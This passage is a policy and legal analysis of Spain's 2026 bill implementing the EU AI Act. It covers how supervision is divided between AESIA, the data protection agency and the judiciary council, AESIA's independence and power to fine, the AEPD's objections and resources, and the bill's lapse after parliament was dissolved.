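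The bill also gives a role to authorities that protect fundamental rights. If a market surveillance authority found that a high-risk system complied with the Act but still endangered health or fundamental rights, it would have to inform the relevant ministries and rights authorities within ten working days and obtain their opinion. The AEPD, in turn, would have to pass the documents to the competent supervisor if it came across signs of an AI Act offence in a data protection case.

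### The promise to change AESIA's legal form

All this would leave a large part of the system in the hands of an agency that a secretary of state presides over. The government addressed the problem in the bill's second additional provision. Within six months of the law's entry into force, it would have to start the legislative or regulatory process for a new legal status guaranteeing AESIA "full organic and functional independence". The new rules would have to include:

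- freedom from instructions when AESIA inspects, supervises or imposes sanctions;
- a transparent procedure for appointing its senior management, with fixed terms and limited grounds for dismissal;
- rules on conflicts of interest, and enough money, staff and technical means.

These guarantees would meet Cotino's 2024 objection about organic independence. They also make it hard to argue that AESIA's 2023 statute is good enough as it stands.

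But the provision gave the government six months to start the reform and set no deadline for finishing it. AESIA would have received its main powers the day after the law's publication and used them under the old statute until the reform was finished. The bill also does not specify which type of public body AESIA would become. It refers to Article 84 of Spain's general law on the public sector (Ley 40/2015), which lists several types, including state agencies and independent administrative authorities. The guarantees point towards an independent administrative authority.

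### From the 2025 draft to the dissolution

The cabinet approved a first draft in March 2025 and chose the urgent procedure, as esmartcity.es (2025) reported. The EU's deadline for designating national authorities passed on 2 August 2025. After a public consultation, the government added an inventory of AI systems used in state administrative procedures and an AI officer for each state body. The AEPD reviewed a version with 37 articles. The cabinet approved the final bill, which had 41 articles, on 26 May 2026, more than fourteen months after the first draft.

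Congress sent the bill to its committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation on 8 June and published it on 12 June, with amendments due by the end of the month. In August, the documentation department of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) compared the bill with other countries' laws in a dossier of the same title. Germany had adopted its implementing law on 28 July. Ireland had designated its authorities by regulation in 2025 and was debating a bill to create an independent AI office, while France and Italy were still working on their rules. Spain had been the first EU country to create an AI supervision agency, but it was no longer ahead in giving its supervisors a legal basis.

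On 5 October, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called a general election for 29 November, and the cabinet dissolved parliament. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills then pending. All of them lapsed, and parliament can debate them only if they are presented again. González Senosiain (2026), in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*, lists the AI bill, which contained the plan for supervising the AI Act, among those that lapsed. He also notes that a separate rule took effect the day Sánchez called the election, requiring companies to give workers a written explanation of the algorithms involved in decisions about their employment.

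A new government could present the same text, but it would be free to change this division of tasks or drop the promise to reform AESIA. It would also have to update the text to reflect the EU's July amendments, including the two new bans.

### Can AESIA fine anyone now?

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that AESIA had held "full power" since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. The date and the amount come from the AI Act, but they do not give a Spanish agency the power to impose the fine. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and €35 million is the fixed maximum for breaches of its bans, though the maximum for a large company can be higher, at 7% of worldwide turnover.

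In the preamble to the bill, the government stated that only a norm with the rank of an act of parliament can define offences, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública gave the same explanation, citing Ley 40/2015, when the cabinet approved the bill. The documentation department of the Congreso de los Diputados also noted that each member state has to designate the authorities and regulate the penalty procedure. AESIA's 2023 statute mentions sanctions, but it is a royal decree, which ranks below an act of parliament. The bill was meant to add the missing rules, including the list of offences, time limits and appeals.

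El Plural's claim is very hard to sustain, because the government told parliament that a statute was indispensable even though it had every reason to present its own agency as fully equipped. A lawyer could reply that the AI Act applies directly and already describes the banned conduct and the maximum fine. That argument has some merit, particularly for the bans, but the Act also requires member states to lay down the rules on penalties, and a company fined without them would have an obvious ground of appeal.

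The bill would also have set lower fines for most breaches involving high-risk systems than the maximum La Moncloa advertised, €15 million or 3% of turnover. Article 30 reserves that maximum for failing to report a serious incident. Most other breaches by companies, including a hiring tool's failure to meet the technical requirements, would have carried a fine of at most €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, about half the AI Act's fixed maximum and a third of its percentage.

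The gap has mattered less for high-risk systems because the EU postponed the main duties that apply to them. De la Serna pointed out in August that the postponement includes the protection against AI tools in employment and migration. The gap matters more for the bans and the transparency duties, which already bind companies. The AEPD can still act against a banned system, but only under data protection law. A future statute could not punish earlier breaches, since the Spanish constitution forbids retroactive penalties. On the government's own reading, AESIA also cannot fine anyone for breaching the two newer bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, until a Spanish statute defines the offence.

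## Where the data protection agency and the government part

The legal service of the AEPD (2026) reviewed the earlier draft in its report 0005/2026, before the cabinet approved the bill in May. Three of its many objections concern how far AESIA may intervene in an independent authority's work, who should supervise AI in policing, and who pays. The government rewrote nearly all the clauses on AESIA's intervention and relieved the AEPD of supervising AI in policing, as the agency had asked, but the bill gave it no money. In June, Cotino still expressed concern publicly that the bill relied too little on his agency.

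### How far AESIA may reach

The draft made the AEPD a market surveillance authority but gave AESIA a role in several of the AEPD's tasks. The AEPD's lawyers objected each time on much the same grounds. Article 74(8) of the AI Act reserves certain fields for authorities that take no instructions, and the AEPD's statute forbids its staff to seek or accept any. The lawyers argued that an authority chosen for its independence cannot depend on another agency to do its work. In most cases they asked for an express exemption for independent administrative authorities.

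The table sets the draft clauses, as the AEPD quoted or described them, beside the bill published by the Congreso de los Diputados.

| Subject | Earlier draft | 2026 bill | Objection met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions of the joint commission | Not binding on independent administrative authorities (Art. 7.5) | Not binding on them or the CGPJ (Art. 8.8) | Yes, already in the draft |
| AESIA's own coordination | Coordination measures, with no exemption (Art. 7.4) | AESIA encourages cooperation (Art. 8.7) | In substance |
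| Serious incidents | AESIA promotes, coordinates or adopts measures (Art. 5.13) | AESIA may propose, promote or coordinate them (Art. 5.12) | Largely |
| Technical assistance | May include handling cases and exercising public powers (Art. 5.16) | Auxiliary help with cases; support with public powers only if it leaves independence intact (Art. 5.14) | In part |
| Sandboxes | AESIA must report before another authority creates one (Art. 8) | No prior report (Art. 11) | Yes |
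| Anonymous reports | A single channel at AESIA (Art. 29) | No AESIA channel; general whistleblower law applies (Art. 10) | In part |
| Reports on resources | To AESIA, yearly or on request (Art. 5.14) | To the Commission through AESIA, every two years (Art. 5.13) | Yes |
| Notified bodies | The ministry's AI directorate supervises and sanctions them (Art. 4.2) | Exemption for authorities acting as notified bodies under Article 74(8) (Art. 4.6) | In substance |

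The emergency clause was the most serious of these. Under the draft, if a facial recognition system supervised by the AEPD had started flagging innocent travellers at a border, AESIA could have ordered its own measures while the AEPD was still investigating. The AEPD pointed out that another article already gave the competent authority the power to order provisional measures, so the two agencies could have issued conflicting orders.

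The government could answer that one incident can affect several authorities' fields, because the same faulty model may be running in hospitals, banks and airports. The clause also required AESIA to work with the other authorities and respect their powers. These are good reasons to have one coordinator, but weaker reasons to let it give orders in another authority's field. The bill removed the word "adopt", with the drawback that AESIA cannot step in if the competent authority reacts too slowly.

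The AEPD and the government agreed that coordination was needed. The legal scholar Jove Villares (2025), who studied the government's draft, identified where overlaps were most likely and coordination most necessary. The AEPD welcomed the rule that the joint commission's decisions would not bind independent authorities, and wanted the same rule for AESIA's coordination measures. The bill instead reduced AESIA's role to encouraging cooperation. As a result, no one can impose a common approach on the AEPD and the CGPJ, which would supervise some of the most sensitive systems.

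The AEPD's case was weaker on sandboxes. The AI Act calls for cooperation between authorities, and the lawyers argued that requiring a prior report from AESIA would create dependence. But such a report is not normally binding, and the government had a sensible reason to want one, because companies use sandboxes to obtain legal certainty and wouldn't get it if different supervisors gave contradictory advice. The bill's preamble still calls for uniform criteria, but each authority could create a sandbox in its own field if it had the resources, and would only have to notify the EU through AESIA.

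The AEPD also objected that a single channel for anonymous reports would let AESIA decide in practice whether a case began. If an employee reported that a company was scraping faces from the internet, the report would go to AESIA, even though the data protection authorities were to enforce the ban on that practice. The AEPD wanted independent authorities to have their own channels. But it recommended a single window for ordinary complaints, because people cannot easily tell which authority is responsible.

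The government could have used the same reasoning to defend the anonymous channel, particularly if AESIA had to forward every report. The bill includes the single window for complaints but drops AESIA's anonymous channel. It refers people who learn of a breach through their work to Spain's whistleblower law and the independent authority that protects them. It does not expressly give the AEPD its own channel.

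The lawyers overstated their case on technical assistance. They described Article 5.16 of the draft as if AESIA would take over whenever an authority lacked the means. That rule was in Article 5.9, which, as they had noted themselves, did not apply to the AEPD. Article 5.16 only allowed assistance by agreement, and the AEPD could have refused to sign, though it would have had little real choice if it had no money to hire its own experts.

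Their argument about notified bodies, the organisations that assess AI systems, also had a gap. They claimed that the Act provides for penalties against "operators", a term that does not cover these bodies, but Article 99(4)(f), which the bill cites, expressly provides for fines on them. The stronger objection was that the AEPD would act as a notified body for certain immigration and police systems, and a directorate of the digital ministry could then have punished it. The bill exempts authorities in that position but keeps the directorate's power over other notified bodies.

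The legal service did not repeat the doubt about AESIA's own independence that Cotino had published in 2024. It defended the AEPD against AESIA but did not ask the government to reform AESIA. The draft contained no such reform either, and its second additional provision dealt with AESIA's copying of protected works during investigations. The government added its promise to reform AESIA later, going further on this point than the AEPD had asked.

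### Police and courts

Article 5.3 of the draft gave data protection authorities several tasks related to crime. The AEPD asked the government to reconsider three of them: supervising the ban on predicting crimes solely from profiling, the ban on real-time biometric identification by the police, and the high-risk law enforcement systems in point 6 of Annex III.

The AEPD relied on Organic Law 7/2021, Spain's data protection law for police and criminal justice. That law amended the rules on the judiciary so that the CGPJ and the prosecution service supervise data processing for judicial purposes. The AEPD argued that the reasons for that arrangement also justified having the same bodies supervise crime-related AI, and that Article 74(8) of the AI Act permitted this.

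The argument is convincing for a system that helps a court assess evidence, but less so for much of what the police do. The police may use a tool that estimates whether a suspect will reoffend, or one that searches recorded footage, long before a judge sees the case. The AEPD wrote only that it was not the sole competent authority in this field, which implies that it is one of them.

The government had a good case for its original choice. Article 74(8) names data protection authorities first, and the European Data Protection Board had recommended them. The AEPD also knows more about biometric data than the CGPJ does. For police systems used outside court proceedings, the draft seems better founded than the AEPD's alternative.

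The government nevertheless granted the request. The bill gives the CGPJ all three tasks and adds biometric systems in policing, which were not on the AEPD's list. It cites the chapter of the judiciary law that contains the rule on which the AEPD had relied. The bill leaves out the prosecution service, probably wisely, because the government proposes the attorney general and designating that office could have raised doubts under Article 74(8).

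Two related objections had less success. The AI Act allows the police to identify people in real time only if national law expressly permits it and sets detailed rules for authorisation. The draft no longer contained such rules but would still have punished the police for acting without an authorisation. The AEPD called this a reference to nothing and asked the government to add the rules or delete the offence. An offence of acting without authorisation assumes that the police can obtain one, although the government could reply that the penalty makes sense because every such operation is illegal without national rules. Article 1 of the bill does not list an authorisation procedure among the law's subjects, and breaching the ban on real-time identification remains an offence.

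The AEPD's other objection was about disciplining public employees, which matters more because supervisors could not fine public bodies. The draft required the supervisor to propose disciplinary action when there was enough evidence against the employees responsible. The AEPD also wanted the law to list which AI offences count as disciplinary faults. The bill instead weakened the supervisor's role, as Article 39 only allows it to inform the body in charge of personnel, which then considers whether to act.

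### AESIA as supervisor of election AI

Article 74(8) also covers systems intended to influence elections or voters, and biometric systems used in democratic processes. The bill assigns both to AESIA through an amendment to the electoral law. It excludes tools that only help to organise a campaign, because voters are not directly exposed to their output.

AESIA does not meet the standard under its 2023 statute, mainly because a secretary of state presides over it. If a governing party used an AI system to persuade undecided voters, a member of the government's administration would preside over the agency investigating it. The agency might act fairly, but Article 74(8) requires safeguards that do not depend on whether it does.

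According to the preamble to its founding decree in the BOE (2023), AESIA was to take on all the AI tasks that Spain had to assume as an EU member state. The EU had not yet settled the final Act. According to the 2026 preamble, "justice and democracy" require supervisors with a special independent status, which is why the AEPD was chosen for borders and the CGPJ for justice. The remaining cases go to AESIA, with no explanation of how it meets that requirement for elections.

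The government's best defence is its promised reform of AESIA's legal status, because the government postponed the agency's role in elections until that reform took effect. The promised guarantees could satisfy Article 74(8) if they covered everyone who runs the agency. The secretary of state could hardly remain its president, because the government can dismiss a secretary of state at any time.

Neither the AEPD's report nor the August dossier by the Congreso de los Diputados raises this problem. The AEPD quotes Article 74(8) in full but discusses it in relation to crime and its own independence. It may not have raised the problem because the draft it reviewed was an ordinary law with three final provisions, none of which amended the electoral law. The dossier mentions only the general duty of independence. The objection therefore comes from comparing the Act with the bill, although the government's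 decision to postpone AESIA's role suggests it also saw the difficulty.

### A law at no cost

In its impact assessment for the draft, the government predicted no budgetary cost. It reasoned that supervisors could sign agreements with AESIA for the most technical work, and that AESIA already had the staff to do it.

The AEPD objected that this would breach the duty in Article 70(3) of the AI Act to provide adequate resources and permanent expert staff. AESIA's help would cover only part of the work. A supervisor has to handle complaints, record incidents, advise companies, warn the public, carry out inspections and withdraw products from the market. The AEPD said it could not do all this with its existing resources.

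The agency had already estimated that the first draft would require €3 million for a new AI subdirectorate with 31 posts and 7 support posts. For the tasks added in the later version, it asked for five posts at level 28 and two at level 26, both near the top of the Spanish civil service scale, at a cost of €450,000. The report calls this amount "additional", so it does not replace the earlier estimate. Together, the requests total €3.45 million and 45 posts, or about 18% of the 248 staff Cotino had mentioned at his hearing.

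That total is not a reliable estimate of what the AEPD would have needed under the 2026 bill. The agency's report deducts nothing for the crime-related tasks it was also asking to give up, and the bill then changed the distribution of tasks again.

The government had a reasonable argument for sharing experts. AI engineers are scarce, and seven authorities competing for them could cost the state more than one pool at AESIA. The Act also does not require a separate budget line for each supervisor. But Article 70(3) applies to every national authority, and staff borrowed under an agreement are a poor substitute for permanent staff. The forecast of no cost is hard to defend, since even a shared pool would need to grow as its work increased.

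The bill made this forecast even less plausible. To protect other authorities' independence, the government limited the assistance from AESIA that was supposed to make the law cost nothing. Yet the chapter on supervision and the additional provisions give the AEPD no money or posts, and the bill promises sufficient resources only for AESIA. Other supervisors would report every two years on whether their resources were adequate, which might reveal a shortage but would not fix it. The AEPD had also asked for at least six months to prepare before the law took effect, but the bill would have applied from the day after publication.

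Cotino made a similar complaint in public. According to the summary of ElHuffPost's *España es el país de la UE que más sanciona por protección* (2026), he said the AEPD's regulatory challenges had grown but its resources had not. He was also open to a new strategy that would stop the agency from using cannon fire "to kill flies". This strategy would presumably free staff for more important cases, but it would not supply the AI specialists the legal service wanted.

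### A larger role and fewer tasks

Cotino criticised the bill in an interview published on 11 June 2026, the day before Congress published the text. According to the summary of the interview, ElHuffPost's *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD)* (2026), he was concerned that the bill did not rely on the AEPD enough. In the headline, he predicts facial recognition in Spain's public spaces, though not to the extent seen in China or the United States, and calls for safeguards. Four days later, the headline of ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) again described the bill as a worry for the country's top data protection authority and included the quotation "society must be vigilant".

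This seems to conflict with the legal service's request to drop crime-related AI, unless Cotino wanted the agency to have a larger role in other areas. The agency could consider the CGPJ better placed to supervise AI in criminal cases and still want a say on hiring tools or emotion recognition at work, both of which the bill gives to AESIA. *Contar con*, the Spanish expression in the summary, can also mean involving someone, so he may have wanted more consultation rather than more powers. The summary does not mention a specific task.

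The AEPD would also lose less by giving up supervision of police AI than it might seem from the list of tasks. Under the competence that Cotino Hueso had already claimed in the Canary Islands, it could still apply data protection law to the police, except where the processing is for judicial purposes.

Facial recognition is harder to reconcile. The AEPD had asked not to supervise the ban on real-time identification by the police, the technology's most intrusive use in public spaces. That request also fits poorly with what Cotino told deputies in February 2025, when he expected the agency to have to act on facial recognition and policing. He has been more consistent on safeguards. When asked in the Canary Islands about police facial recognition, he said its legal basis had to be clear and specific, and the legal service later asked for the missing authorisation rules. But wanting clear rules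 does not explain why another body should enforce them. The president and his agency's lawyers may simply have had different priorities.

It is reasonable to suspect institutional self-interest in the AEPD's position, since it wanted more money, more autonomy and protection from sanctions, and asked to give up work that could bring it into conflict with the police and the courts. But its request to give up tasks does not fit the simpler charge that it was collecting powers. Self-interest could explain a request for either more work or less, so it is a poor test of whether an objection is right.

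The legal texts are a better test. They show that the AEPD was plainly right about the AI Act's two-year reporting cycle, but that parts of its reasoning on technical assistance and the penalties for notified bodies were wrong. Its estimate of €3.45 million deserves the most caution, because the agency calculated its own needs and would have received the money. The government also had an interest, since AESIA belongs to the digital ministry, which promoted the bill. Most of the government's concessions were easy to make, such as removing a word or a reporting duty, and it did not answer the request for staff and money.
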